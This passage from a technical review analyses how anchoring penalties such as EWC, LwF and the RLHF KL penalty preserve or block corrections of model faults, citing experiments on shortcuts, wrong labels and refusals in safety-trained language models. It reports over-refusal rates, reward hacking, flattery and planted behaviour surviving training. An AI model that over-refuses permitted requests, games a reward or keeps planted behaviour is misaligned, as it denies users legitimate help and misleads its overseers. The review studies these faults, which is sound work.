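Using the squared length avoids computing a separate gradient for every output. It made no measurable difference to forgetting in the paper's tests, but it has odd consequences in the one-weight model. If the outputs are the two probabilities, the importance weight is 0.14 at 90% confidence and zero when the model is undecided, because the length is then at its minimum. *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (Benzing, 2020) mentions that the published MAS code seems to use raw scores instead of probabilities. If the output is the raw score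 $w$, the importance weight is $2w$, which rises from 4.4 at 90% confidence to 9.2 at 99%. This version protects a confident false "yes" more firmly than a hesitant one, whereas EWC does the reverse.

Because MAS needs no labels, a developer can compute its importance weights on whatever inputs the model receives in use. Aljundi and colleagues tested this on a network that learned eight image tasks, starting with flower recognition. They computed the importance weights on a single kind of flower. By the end, the network had lost 2% of its accuracy on that kind and 8% on the whole flower dataset. Accuracy on the last task reached 84%, compared with 69% without this specialisation, because the penalty left more of the network free to change.

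So the choice of reference data controls what MAS protects, but it selects by topic and frequency of use, so MAS protects common mistakes along with common successes. To loosen the penalty on a fault, a developer would have to leave out the inputs that reveal it, which requires already knowing where the model is wrong.

### Three measures, one quantity?

SI, MAS and EWC come from very different arguments, but Benzing found that their importance weights are nearly the same in practice. The peer-reviewed version, *Unifying Importance Based Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (2022), keeps the central claim that SI and MAS both approximate the square root of the Fisher information.

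Batch noise biases SI. Benzing built an unbiased version that estimates the slope from a second, independent batch, and found that the bias in ordinary SI was five to six times as large as the unbiased part. Ordinary SI is therefore essentially a sum of squared batch gradients. The networks used the Adam optimiser, which divides each step by $\sqrt{v}$, where $v$ is a running average of squared gradients. Each contribution to the sum is thus a squared gradient divided by $\sqrt{v}$, and the total is roughly $v / \sqrt{v} = \sqrt{v}$. Since $v$ is a common stand-in for the Fisher information, SI ends up close to the square root of the Fisher information.

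For MAS, the argument assumes that the network is confident, so that one answer with probability $q$ dominates the output. Then

$$\left| \frac{\partial \, \lVert f \rVert^2}{\partial \theta_i} \right| \approx 2 q^2 \left| \frac{\partial \log q}{\partial \theta_i} \right|$$

This is the absolute gradient of the log-probability multiplied by a factor that varies little between confident answers. EWC averages the squares of such gradients. If the gradients roughly follow a bell curve centred on zero, their average absolute size is proportional to the square root of EWC's average. The derivation holds whether or not the confident answer is right.

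Benzing checked the argument on ten shuffled-digit tasks and on six photograph tasks of ten classes each, drawn from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On the digits, the correlation between SI and $\sqrt{v}$ was almost 1. It was high on the first photograph task but weaker on the later ones, where a strong penalty disturbed the training steps. MAS correlated with the square root of the Fisher information at about 0.9 on the digits and nearly 1 on the photographs. The table shows average accuracy across the tasks.

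| Importance weights | Shuffled digits | CIFAR photographs |
|---|---|---|
| SI | 97.2% | 74.4% |
| SI, bias only | 97.2% | 75.1% |
| SI, bias removed | 96.3% | 72.5% |
| MAS | 97.3% | 73.7% |
| Square root of the Fisher information | 97.1% | 73.5% |
| Fisher information (EWC) | 97.1% | 73.1% |

The second and third rows are the strongest evidence. The bias-only version multiplies each step by pure noise, so it should fail if SI works by crediting parameters for the fall in the loss. It does as well as SI or slightly better, and removing the bias makes SI worse. Benzing also predicted that SI would do worse with large batches, which contain less noise. With 2,048 examples per batch, SI's accuracy on the photographs fell to 70.0%, while a method that directly uses a corrected estimate of squared gradients reached 74.4%.

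Kutalev (2022), in *Correlation of the importances of neural network weights calculated by modern methods*, found similar agreement in one small network trained on ten shuffled-digit tasks. In each layer, MAS had a correlation above 0.8 with both the Fisher information and SI, while the correlation between SI and the Fisher information was above 0.75. Squaring the MAS weights brought them closer to the Fisher information, as Benzing's analysis predicts. A fourth measure, which adds up the signal passing through each connection, had a correlation with the others that ranged from about 0.6 in the input layers to below zero in the output layer, yet Kutalev describes it as about as good at preventing forgetting. Together with the uniform penalty's strong results on shuffled digits, this suggests that retention tests don't distinguish well between different importance weights.

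The unification may not hold for faulty models. SI's $v$ comes from training labels, so it approximates the empirical Fisher, which Benzing considers close to the Fisher information when the model classifies most training images correctly and confidently. Where the model contradicts its labels, the two can differ, as they did by a factor of 81 in the one-weight model. Benzing and Kutalev worked with correctly labelled images, so their correlations don't show how similar the measures are for a model with systematic errors. SI might then protect an error more or less firmly than MAS does, depending on whether the training labels opposed the error or taught it.

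### Copying the old outputs

Learning without Forgetting (LwF), the method that Li and Hoiem proposed, anchors outputs directly. Before training on the new task, the developer runs the new images through the old network and records its probabilities for the old classes. The network then learns the new labels while a second loss keeps its old-class probabilities close to the recorded ones:

$$L_{\text{old}} = -\sum_k y'_k \log \hat{y}'_k, \qquad y'_k = \frac{y_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j y_j^{1/T}}$$

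Here $y_k$ is the recorded probability of class $k$, and $\hat{y}'_k$ is the new network's probability after the same adjustment. Setting $T$ to 2 gives small probabilities more weight, so the new network also copies how the old one distributed probability among the wrong classes. The calculation doesn't use the old task's images or labels.

Li and Hoiem observe that a network would keep its old accuracy if its outputs on all relevant images stayed exactly the same. It would also keep its old errors, and one of their starting networks misclassified about 43% of the ImageNet validation images.

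How well LwF preserves the old outputs depends on the new images. When a network trained to recognise places went on to learn bird species, its accuracy on places fell by 3.8 points with LwF and by 8.4 points without a penalty. When the ImageNet network learned handwritten digits, which are a poor sample of its old inputs, it lost 7.3 points even with LwF.

In these experiments the old and new tasks have separate output layers, so a recorded answer never directly contradicts a new label. In a correction, the same output has to satisfy both. Suppose that the one-weight model gives a false "yes" at 90%, and that the developer trains it towards "no" while penalising departures from the recorded probabilities, with $T = 1$. The two losses balance at

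$$p = \frac{0.9 \, \lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

The false "yes" falls to 45% with equal weight on both losses, but stays at 82% with $\lambda = 10$. In effect, the penalty adds the old error to the training data as a soft label.

Since LwF compares the outputs themselves, it doesn't share EWC's weak protection of very confident answers, whether they are skills or faults.

### The KL penalty in training from human feedback

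Developers of language models use output anchoring routinely in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several replies to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which reply they prefer. The language model then learns to produce replies with a high predicted reward. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtracted a penalty from that reward:

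$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the predicted reward for reply $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the anchor model (called the reference model in this literature), and $\beta$ is the penalty strength. Averaged over replies from $\pi$, the second term is $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

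*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) gives two purposes for the penalty, preserving the reference model's knowledge and limiting reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep text coherent and on topic, because they asked their raters to judge only style.

The best possible model under this objective has a simple form, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states as a theorem:

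$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

For a question with two answers, the new odds of "yes" are the old odds multiplied by $\exp((r_{\text{yes}} - r_{\text{no}})/\beta)$. If the reference model gives a false "yes" at odds of nine to one and the reward model scores both answers equally, the odds stay at nine to one, just as they would if "yes" were true. If the reward model scores the correct "no" one point higher, the probability of the false "yes" falls from 90% to 77% with $\beta = 1$ and to 55% with $\beta = 0.5$. Reaching even odds takes a reward advantage of $2.2\beta$, or $4.6\beta$ if the reference model began at 99%. When the reference model is confidently wrong, the right answer is among the replies it gives low probability, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the model is penalised for making such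 replies more likely.

The same arithmetic can also favour the truth. If the raters preferred agreement and the false "yes" earns the extra point, its probability rises to 96% with $\beta = 1$, whereas training without a penalty would push it towards certainty. Whether the anchor helps or harms depends on whether the reference model or the reward model is closer to the truth on that question, which the penalty doesn't measure. The human judgements enter only through $r$, and they don't necessarily measure correctness either. Ziegler and colleagues warn that a model can satisfy its raters by exploiting quirks in how they label.

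Even a reward based on correct answers has to compete with the penalty. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), programs usually give the reward once, at the end of a reply, but apply the penalty at every token (a word or word fragment). In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) took a small GPT-2 model that had learned to add numbers of up to seven digits and trained it further on eight-digit numbers, rewarding only a correct final sum. Most failures came from a few tokens at which the model treated the number as if it were shorter. With the standard penalty, the probability of the right token often rose and then returned to its starting level. The researchers consider the penalty the likely cause.

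Vassoyan and colleagues' remedy multiplies the penalty on each token by the old model's confidence, so that the new model can move more freely where the old one was unsure. With this change, the model learned the longer sums much better. They acknowledge that this doesn't deal with overconfidence, because a token that the old model got wrong with near certainty still carries almost the full penalty.

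Some developers periodically replace the reference model with the current one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that if each round of training reaches its optimum, $k$ rounds have the same effect as one round with $\beta/k$. With $\beta = 1$ and a one-point reward for the correct "no", three rounds would reduce the probability of the false "yes" from 90% to 31%. These resets let any persistent reward overcome the old anchor, including a reward for flattery, and the flattery would then become part of the new anchor.

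The table compares the penalties on an error that the original labels or ratings rewarded.

| Penalty | What it anchors | Do labels enter the penalty? | Could it tell a rewarded error from a right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | All parameters equally | No | No; it uses only the old parameters |
| EWC | Parameters that affect the output probabilities | No, unless the program uses the empirical Fisher | No; the labels repeat the error |
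| SI | Parameters credited with lowering the training loss | Yes, as given in training | No; learning the error lowered the loss |
| MAS | Parameters that affect the size of the output | No | No; it measures only sensitivity |
| LwF | Old outputs on new inputs | No | No; it copies both |
| KL penalty in RLHF | Probabilities of replies | No; ratings enter through the reward | No; equal rewards leave the old odds unchanged |

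## What happens in experiments when the preserved behaviour is wrong?

None of these penalties can distinguish an error that the original training rewarded from correct behaviour that it rewarded. How much of the error survives further training depends on the penalty and on how strongly the new training opposes the error. A short calculation gives a rough prediction to compare with the experiments.

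### How much of a correction gets through

Suppose that a model has a fault, and that moving one parameter by a distance $d$ would remove it. The developer attempts a correction, meaning further training to remove the fault. The loss on the correction data is quadratic with curvature $h$, so a larger $h$ means that the loss rises more steeply when the parameter misses its target. As in the earlier example of a parameter drawn from 1 towards 3, the parameter stops where the new loss and the penalty pull equally hard. If it has moved by $m$ at that point, the share of the correction that gets through is

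$$\frac{m}{d} = \frac{h}{h + \lambda F}$$

When $\lambda F$ equals $h$, the parameter moves half way to its corrected value. When $\lambda F$ is three times $h$, it moves 25% of the way, and when $\lambda F$ is nine times $h$, it moves 10%. In the last case, a developer can raise the figure to 53% by multiplying the correction loss by ten.

The formula also applies to harmful training. If the new data would give a model a new fault, the model acquires only 10% of that fault at a ratio of nine. A strong anchor should therefore keep out new faults as well as preserve old ones.

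One weight often serves several behaviours, and their contributions to its importance add up. Suppose the inputs a model answers honestly contribute 4 to a weight's Fisher information, and the inputs on which it flatters the user contribute 1. With $h$ and $\lambda$ both at 1, a correction of the flattery moves the weight $1/(1+5)$, or one sixth, of the intended distance. Most of the resistance comes from the honest answers. If the developer could identify every flattering answer and leave it out of the reference data, the correction would still move the weight only one fifth of the intended distance. If the weight served only the flattery, the fraction would be one half.

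Some of that resistance is justified, because moving the shared weight would also change the honest answers. A better correction would change other weights. Suppose a second weight affects only the flattery, and affects it as strongly as the shared weight does. Its importance is 1, so training moves it five times as far as the shared weight, and together the two achieve 55% of the intended change in the flattering output. With ten such extra weights, training achieves 91% of the intended change.

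This route exists because EWC keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. With the full matrix, the correction would stop at one half, however many extra weights the network had. So a stronger penalty should leave more of a fault in place, but under ordinary EWC a deliberate correction may still succeed if the network has extra weights.

### A colour shortcut that reaches the next task

In *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation* (2023), Lee, Jung and Moon deliberately taught image classifiers a fault and tracked it through later training. The peer-reviewed version, *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2024), keeps the design and adds more tests.

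In one experiment, researchers divided the 100 classes of colour photographs in CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes each. To bias a task, they turned most of the images in five classes grey and left most of the images in the other five in colour. They used seven levels of bias, from none, where half the images in every class were grey, to the highest, where 99% were grey in five classes and 99% were in colour in the other five. A network trained on a biased task can narrow down the class by checking whether an image is in colour, but this shortcut misleads it when an image from a mostly grey class is in colour.

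To measure the fault, Lee and colleagues prepared every test image in both forms. They took the images the network classified correctly, switched each one to its other form, and counted how often the answer became wrong. If a network gets 60 images right and then gets 15 of those wrong after the switch, its bias score is 25%.

In the main experiment, a network learned one task and then another with different classes. The first task had either the strongest colour bias or none. The second never had any, so any difference between the networks' bias scores on it had to come from the first. The researchers tried EWC penalty strengths from one to a billion. A stronger penalty also makes the second task harder to learn, so they compared networks with a similar balance between forgetting the first task and failing to learn the second.

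Without a penalty, the bias score on the second task was 11.53% after a biased first task and 10.72% after an unbiased one, a small gap for an average over four runs. Lee and colleagues report a wider gap with EWC and LwF, and it mostly kept widening as the methods held the network closer to its earlier state. Accuracy on the second task was about the same whether or not the first had been biased, so the gap doesn't simply reflect poorer learning.

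They also fed each network trained with EWC the colour and grey versions of the second task's test images and compared the activity in its second-to-last layer. If a network ignores colour, the two versions should produce similar activity. Across eight penalty strengths and all seven levels of bias, the similarity fell as the penalty grew and as the first task became more biased. The networks had built colour into the features they learned on the first task, and the penalty kept those features in use.

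The formula predicts this pattern, but the second task probably pushed only weakly against the fault. Colour didn't help the network on the balanced images, but nobody had chosen them to oppose the shortcut. Bias also carried over when the researchers replayed stored images from the first task or reserved part of the network for it. Methods that preserve what a network has learned seem to preserve its shortcuts too, whether or not they use an anchoring penalty.

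### When the new data carry the fault

Lee and colleagues then reversed the order, with an unbiased first task and a strongly biased second one, and measured whether answers on the first task came to depend on colour. They did, and the effect was largest with no penalty. Methods that left the network freer to change let more of the new bias spread to the old task. Here the penalty protected good behaviour from bad training, again as the formula predicts. A developer would need to know which of the two tasks was faulty to choose $\lambda$ well.

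In a sequence of ten tasks, bias in the first could still raise the bias score on the tenth, even though the tasks in between were unbiased. The effect was strongest when the methods most strongly restricted changes to the network. In a sequence of five tasks with LwF, the bias score on the last task rose with the number of earlier tasks that were biased.

Some tests used more natural biases. In one, the network had to sort photographs of faces into young and old, with training images in which most of the young people were women and most of the old people were men. Because it is hard to turn a photograph of a man into one of a woman, the researchers instead measured the difference in accuracy between the two groups. The pattern under the penalties was similar. However, Lee and colleagues found in the 2023 version that without a penalty, the first task's bias had no visible effect on the second,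 so some faults fade when no penalty preserves them.

The 2024 version adds satellite images and text. In the text test, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the first dataset, negations such as "never" are far more common in contradictions, which gives the model a shortcut. The researchers again found that bias spread in both directions, and that how much it spread depended on how strongly the method limited changes to the network.

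In a more realistic test, they gave each of ten colour-and-grey tasks a randomly chosen level of bias. They also tried a repair that stores a small set of images, balanced between colour and grey, and retrains only the network's last layer on those images. The table gives averages over all ten tasks, with 1,000 stored images.

| Training method | Accuracy | Bias score | Accuracy after repair | Bias score after repair |
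|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 20.5% | 52.9% | 31.0% | 46.5% |
| EWC | 41.1% | 46.2% | 47.5% | 37.2% |
| LwF | 67.8% | 28.3% | 70.5% | 20.6% |

The networks trained with a penalty have lower bias scores here than the one trained without. When every task may contain the fault, a penalty can keep out more of it from new tasks than it preserves from old ones. The comparison is rough, though, because the network without a penalty had forgotten most of what it learned, and its bias score varied widely between runs.

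The repair lowers bias without lowering accuracy in this test, but it needs each image to be labelled as grey or colour. Someone must therefore already know that colour shouldn't affect the answer. Lee and colleagues warn that the features beneath the last layer may remain biased.

*Issues for Continual Learning in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (2023), a workshop paper by the same researchers, describes the opposite danger. After a network had learned a colour bias from its second task, they applied a standard debiasing method without protecting the first task. This reduced the bias on the second task, but accuracy on the first fell sharply. A developer who removes the penalty to fix a fault may therefore lose sound skills too.

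### Correcting a biased fact-checker

One compromise is to keep the penalty while correcting the model's faults. Thorne and Vlachos (2020) did this with fact-checking models in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*. The models take a short claim and some sentences from Wikipedia, and classify the sentences as supporting the claim, refuting it or containing too little information to do either.

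The claims in the training data, a collection called FEVER, contain clues to their own labels because the people who wrote them fell into habits of wording. To see how strong the clues are, Thorne and Vlachos trained RoBERTa, a language model, on the claims without the evidence. It chose the right label 61.50% of the time, while guessing among the three labels would give about 33%. With the evidence, it reached 88.93%. A model trained on FEVER can therefore learn to judge a claim partly by its wording.

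For the correction, they used a published set of 1,420 examples in which each claim appears with one passage that supports it and another that refutes it, so the claim's wording alone doesn't help predict the answer. They trained on about 700 of these examples and kept the others as a bias test. The last row of the table shows the result of training on the original data and the correction examples together.

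| Training | BERT, original task | BERT, bias test | RoBERTa, original task | RoBERTa, bias test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 86.88% | 74.77% | 88.12% | 78.34% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 78.82% | 87.07% | 82.51% | 91.01% |
| Uniform penalty | 79.90% | 86.66% | 83.14% | 90.98% |
| EWC | 82.23% | 85.11% | 85.12% | 89.63% |
| All data together | 86.87% | 79.24% | 88.11% | 87.03% |

Plain fine-tuning, which continues training on the correction data with no penalty, raised BERT's score on the bias test by 12.3 points and lowered its score on the original task by 8.1. With EWC, the bias test score rose by 10.3 points and the original task score fell by 4.7. EWC therefore kept 84% of the improvement and avoided 42% of the loss. With RoBERTa, it kept 89% of the improvement and avoided almost half the loss.

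This is good evidence that training can correct a fault despite EWC's anchoring. Unlike the second task in the colour experiments, the correction data directly opposed the shortcut, because each claim appeared with both labels. In the formula, $h$ was large in the direction that corrects the shortcut.

The way $\lambda$ was chosen also favoured the correction. Thorne and Vlachos tried ten values between one million and one hundred million, along with several learning rates, and kept the combination that scored best on held-out parts of the correction data. A penalty strong enough to block the correction would have scored poorly and been rejected. A developer who cared most about keeping old skills might well choose a larger $\lambda$. If BERT's 84% is treated as the share in the formula, $\lambda F/h$ is about 0.2, and a penalty ten times as strong would let through only about 34%. Accuracy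 doesn't change in proportion to a parameter, so this is only a rough guide to how much the method of choosing $\lambda$ matters.

Thorne and Vlachos also plotted many settings of EWC and plain fine-tuning together. For the same gain on the bias test, EWC lost less accuracy on the original task. This is more convincing than a comparison at one setting because it rules out the possibility that EWC merely trains the model less. EWC's advantage over the uniform penalty is harder to judge, because EWC did better on the original task but slightly worse on the bias test. The two penalties may just be at different points on a similar trade-off.

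Their version of EWC also differs from the standard one. It uses the empirical Fisher, computed from a sample of 2,000 original examples, and recomputes it before every pass through the correction data, so the importance weights change as the model does. The experiment doesn't show how much the empirical Fisher's extra protection of known errors affected the results.

The researchers also tested models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They tried to correct the poor handling of antonyms in ESIM, an older and smaller type of network. The correction data were themselves flawed, because every example had the label "contradiction". Under plain fine-tuning, the network learned to give that answer to everything, and its accuracy on the original task fell to just above chance. With a suitable EWC penalty, it became nearly perfect on the antonym examples and lost less of its general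 ability.

In a similar test with arithmetic, accuracy on the original task fell from 77.9% to 75.4% with plain fine-tuning and to 76.8% with EWC. But with EWC, the network needed more correction examples to learn the new behaviour.

### How much of the retained accuracy was the bias itself?

BERT was 3.4 points more accurate on the original task after correction with EWC than after plain fine-tuning. Some of the retained accuracy could come from the bias that the correction was meant to remove, rather than from preserved skill. The original test set contains the same clues as the original training data, so a model that still classifies claims by their wording scores higher on it.

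Much of what the model forgot was probably skill. The correction data left out one of the three labels, "not enough information", because every example contained the information needed to decide. Thorne and Vlachos attribute the forgetting to this change. A model that stops using that label has lost a real ability, which EWC would help to keep.

There is also some evidence that part of the shortcut survived. On the bias test, where the clues are useless, BERT scored 2.0 points lower with EWC than with plain fine-tuning. Thorne and Vlachos write that such drops were not significant, but their table doesn't mark BERT's drop as non-significant, and the scores varied by only about half a point across five runs. The drop is therefore unlikely to be chance, although a weaker correction could lower the score for reasons other than the shortcut.

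Neither figure shows how the 3.4 points divide. A more informative test would sort the original examples by whether a model that sees only the claim gets them right. EWC's advantage would be largely retained bias if it appeared mainly where the claim's wording gives the answer away, and largely skill if it also appeared where the wording misleads. Separate scores for the three labels would show how much of the loss came from the missing label.

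The same problem arises with the face photographs. In a sequence of eight tasks, networks trained with EWC to recognise blond hair were 95.0% accurate, with an average accuracy gap between men and women of 28.4 points. After Lee and colleagues retrained the last layer on 160 balanced images, the gap fell to 16.0 points and accuracy to 88.5%. Some of the lost accuracy may have depended on the bias. Some may also have been lost because the retraining used so few images, since the same retraining lowered the accuracy of networks trained with LwF by less than one point, though it narrowed their gap by only four points.

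### After training on wrong labels

A colour shortcut is a rule that a network can apply to new cases, but random labelling errors follow no rule, so a network can only memorise them one by one. *ErrorEraser* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested EWC and two other continual learning methods on CIFAR-10, with such errors in the first task but not in the later ones.

Networks first trained with wrong labels learned the later tasks less well than those first trained with clean ones. Maps of which parts of an image influenced the answer show that networks relied mainly on an animal's face after clean training, but relied more on other parts of the body and the background after training with errors, which may explain the difference. As in the colour experiments, errors in the first task's data harmed learning on later tasks whose own data were sound.

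But the networks also forgot the first task faster if its labels contained errors. If anchoring simply locked in whatever a network had learned, we would expect the same rate of forgetting with or without errors. Cao and colleagues measured forgetting by accuracy on the first task, so we can't tell whether the networks lost sound knowledge and kept the wrong labels they had memorised, or lost some of both.

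Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, offers a possible explanation for the faster forgetting. He shows that EWC's penalty, when computed with the empirical Fisher, approximates a penalty on the squared change in loss on each old example, which penalises improvements as much as deteriorations.

The one-weight model answers "yes" with 90% probability. If "yes" is right, a drop to 50% raises the loss on that example from 0.11 to 0.69. If "yes" is wrong and the label is correct, the same drop lowers the loss from 2.30 to 0.69. The squared change in loss is 0.35 in the first case and 2.59 in the second, so a penalty on it is more than seven times as large for repairing the error as for spoiling the right answer. EWC's local approximation raises this ratio to the 81 found earlier.

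The same thing happens when the label is wrong and the network has not learned it. Wiest reports that these examples dominate the importance weights, while examples the network fits well contribute little. The penalty then mostly protects the parameters connected with a few wrong labels and gives little protection to the network's correct knowledge. That would make a network forget faster after noisy training. But it can't fully explain the results in *ErrorEraser*, because Cao and colleagues draw the same conclusion for all three of their methods, and two of them don't use the Fisher information.

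Wiest's remedy is to divide each example's contribution by the squared size of the gradient at the network's output. In the one-weight model, every example then contributes 1, whether or not its label agrees with the model's answer. In the earlier example of 100 answers, the five errors would supply 5% of the total importance, down from 81%. This stops bad labels from dominating the penalty and removes the extra protection that the empirical Fisher gives to known errors, but the penalty still protects each error as firmly as a right answer. In a test on ImageNet-R, a varied collection of images, the change raised accuracy by 2.0 points over EWC (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1).

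Random errors are probably a poor model for sycophancy, which is consistent and so closer to the colour shortcut. Deliberately planted behaviour is also consistent, and Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020) found in *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners* that it can survive later training under EWC.

### Small networks and later work

Most of this evidence comes from small or old models. The digit networks of Umer and colleagues had two hidden layers of 400 units. Lee and colleagues trained their main image networks, which were of modest size, from scratch. Thorne and Vlachos ran everything on a single graphics card, and their models label pairs of sentences rather than hold conversations.

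Later work has mostly developed the theory and looked for remedies. *Where is the Truth?* (2024) examines task sequences in which the misleading shortcut may change. It shows mathematically that a network trained on all the tasks together can often ignore the shortcuts easily, because a shortcut that works for one task fails for another. Avoiding them is much harder when the tasks arrive one at a time. *Towards Unbiased Continual Learning* reports that biased data push networks towards shortcuts and also make forgetting worse, much as wrong labels did for Cao and colleagues. It proposes a training method to counter both.

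It is unclear how these results change with model size. A larger network may have more spare weights that a correction can use, which would make faults easier to remove under EWC. Thorne and Vlachos tested four models, and the share of the plain fine-tuning gain that remained under EWC was 83% and 110% for two versions of ESIM, 84% for BERT and 89% for RoBERTa. These figures show no clear trend with size, and the models also differ in design. A direct test would train the same fault into models of one design in several sizes, then measure how much of it a fixed correction removes as $\lambda$ rises.

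## What has anchoring preserved in safety-trained language models?

Developers anchor safety-trained language models because further training can weaken their refusals, even when the new data are harmless. Safety training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. If a customer then fine-tunes the model on school mathematics, it may start answering some of those dangerous requests.

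Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, measured how fine-tuning changed the harmfulness of two small models' replies. They gave each model 520 harmful requests, and another language model graded the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5. Qwen3-1.7B scored 1.24 before fine-tuning and 3.42 after training on 100 school maths problems. LLaMA-3.2-3B rose only from 1.11 to 1.38.

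The choice of examples also matters. The LLaMA model scored 1.76 after training on 100 random examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, and 3.70 after training on 100 examples that the researchers picked from the same collection by comparing gradients.

Training on harmless data often erodes a model's refusals, but not always. Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but their table has exceptions. One is the LLaMA model, which scored 1.10 after maths training with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that uses fewer computing resources by freezing the original weights and training small matrices added to them.

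Earlier work suggests why an anchoring penalty might help preserve refusals. Removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its refusals, while removing a random 3% had almost no effect. If refusals depend on so few weights, a penalty could keep those weights close to their original values and let the rest change as the model learns.

### How well EWC protected refusals

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani et al., 2025) compared EWC with six other ways of training a safety-trained model on a new task. The anchor model was LLaMA2-7B trained on 10,000 examples from WildJailbreak, a safety dataset. Half the examples were harmful requests paired with refusals, and half were harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

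They then used LoRA to train it on one of three tasks: 5,000 maths problems, 5,000 film reviews to classify as positive or negative, or 10,000 Python programming exercises. Afterwards they sent the model harmful requests from three test sets, and a separate safety model classified each reply as safe or unsafe. In the table, harmful compliance is the share of requests that got an unsafe reply, and the other columns give the score on the new task.

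| Training method | Maths: harmful compliance | Maths: score | Reviews: harmful compliance | Reviews: score | Code: harmful compliance | Code: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 6.2% | 95.4% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 1.6% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| Learning without Forgetting (LwF) | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.1% | 94.5% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| Merging two models (MagMax) | 16.0% | 22.8% | 2.2% | 90.4% | 9.3% | 14.6% |
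| Constraint on gradients (A-GEM) | 0.9% | 22.6% | 1.6% | 95.4% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| Replay of stored outputs (DER) | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Replay with an unlearning step (Refresh) | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.2% | 87.3% | 0.0% | 20.1% |

With EWC, the model still complied with 44.8% of harmful requests after maths training, so the penalty had preserved too little. After code training, harmful compliance fell from 46.4% to 8.7%, but the code score also fell, from 20.7% to 8.5%, because the penalty obstructed too much of the new learning.

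The tables do not give the anchor model's rate of harmful compliance. It was probably close to zero, because DER trains a model to reproduce the anchor model's outputs on stored safety examples, and the model trained with DER ended at 0.5%. If so, EWC prevented about a third of the increase in harmful compliance from maths training and more than four fifths of the increase from code training.

In the earlier formula, the share that gets through is $h/(h + \lambda F)$. Alssum and colleagues used the same training settings for every task, so $\lambda$ was probably the same, and the importance weights came from the same anchor model. If so, the difference would come from the new tasks, which pushed on different weights by different amounts. A developer who tuned $\lambda$ on the maths task might well choose a value that ruins the code task.

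The anchor model's confidence may also have weakened EWC's protection. A model fresh from safety training is likely to refuse with near certainty, and EWC protects such answers only weakly, especially if the empirical Fisher sets the importance weights. Alssum and colleagues seem to have used the empirical Fisher, since they describe their weights as the sensitivity of the loss. DER avoids this weakness because it compares outputs directly.

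However, the comparison with DER, A-GEM and Refresh is not quite fair to EWC, because those methods had access to 250 or 500 safety examples during the new training, while EWC had only its stored parameters and importance weights. LwF is a closer comparison, since it also used no safety examples. It matched the anchor model's internal activity on the new task's data. When the new task was maths, LwF protected refusals far better than EWC, but lowered the maths score by 4.4 points. The drop was larger for another model, Mistral-7B, where LwF reduced harmful compliance from 83.7% to 12.5% but also lowered the maths score from 49.8% to 36.6%.

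Alssum and colleagues also replaced 10% of the new training data with harmful requests and harmful answers. Harmful compliance rose to between 76.7% and 86.9% under plain fine-tuning but stayed below 6% with DER. They left EWC out of this test because it had performed poorly on the clean data.

In this test, LwF's harmful compliance on all three tasks is the same to one decimal place with and without the harmful examples, which is surprising and may be a copying error. When the harmful share of the maths data rose to 20%, LwF's harmful compliance jumped to 55.6%, while DER's was 3.5%.

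### Did anchoring preserve excessive refusals?

A safety-trained model may mistakenly refuse to explain how to kill a computer process because the request contains the word "kill". If an anchor model does this, a penalty that protects its refusals may protect the mistaken ones too, so over-refusal is a natural place to look for an inherited fault.

Alssum and colleagues trained models on the data with 10% harmful examples, then used three test sets to measure how often those models refused harmless requests that looked harmful. The table includes Lisa, an existing defence that also uses safety examples during the new training.

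| Training method | Refusals after maths | Refusals after reviews | Refusals after code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| LwF | 3.0% | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| DER | 14.4% | 8.9% | 16.1% |
| Lisa | 18.0% | 8.5% | 23.5% |

Alssum and colleagues suggest that DER's models were excessively cautious because of the safety data in their new training, although the anchor model was excessively cautious too. DER and Lisa both add such data, which can make a model more sensitive to anything that resembles a harmful request. LwF adds none, and its models refused far fewer harmless requests.

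We cannot tell from these figures whether the over-refusal was inherited, because they do not include the anchor model's own rate. If the anchor model refused 15% of the harmless requests, DER's 14.4% after maths training would be an old fault preserved. If it refused only 2%, DER must have created most of the problem. A researcher could settle this by giving the same requests to the model before and after the new training and counting how many of the later refusals also occurred before it.

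This test did not include EWC either, so its effect on over-refusal is unknown. EWC's formula gives some reason to expect that a model trained with it would inherit over-refusal from the anchor model. Alssum and colleagues' description of their method implies that they computed EWC's importance weights on the WildJailbreak training examples, half of which were harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. If the anchor model wrongly refused some of those, the parameters behind the wrong refusals counted as important too. Alssum and colleagues do not report checking the anchor model's answers on these examples.

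### Protecting only the sensitive directions

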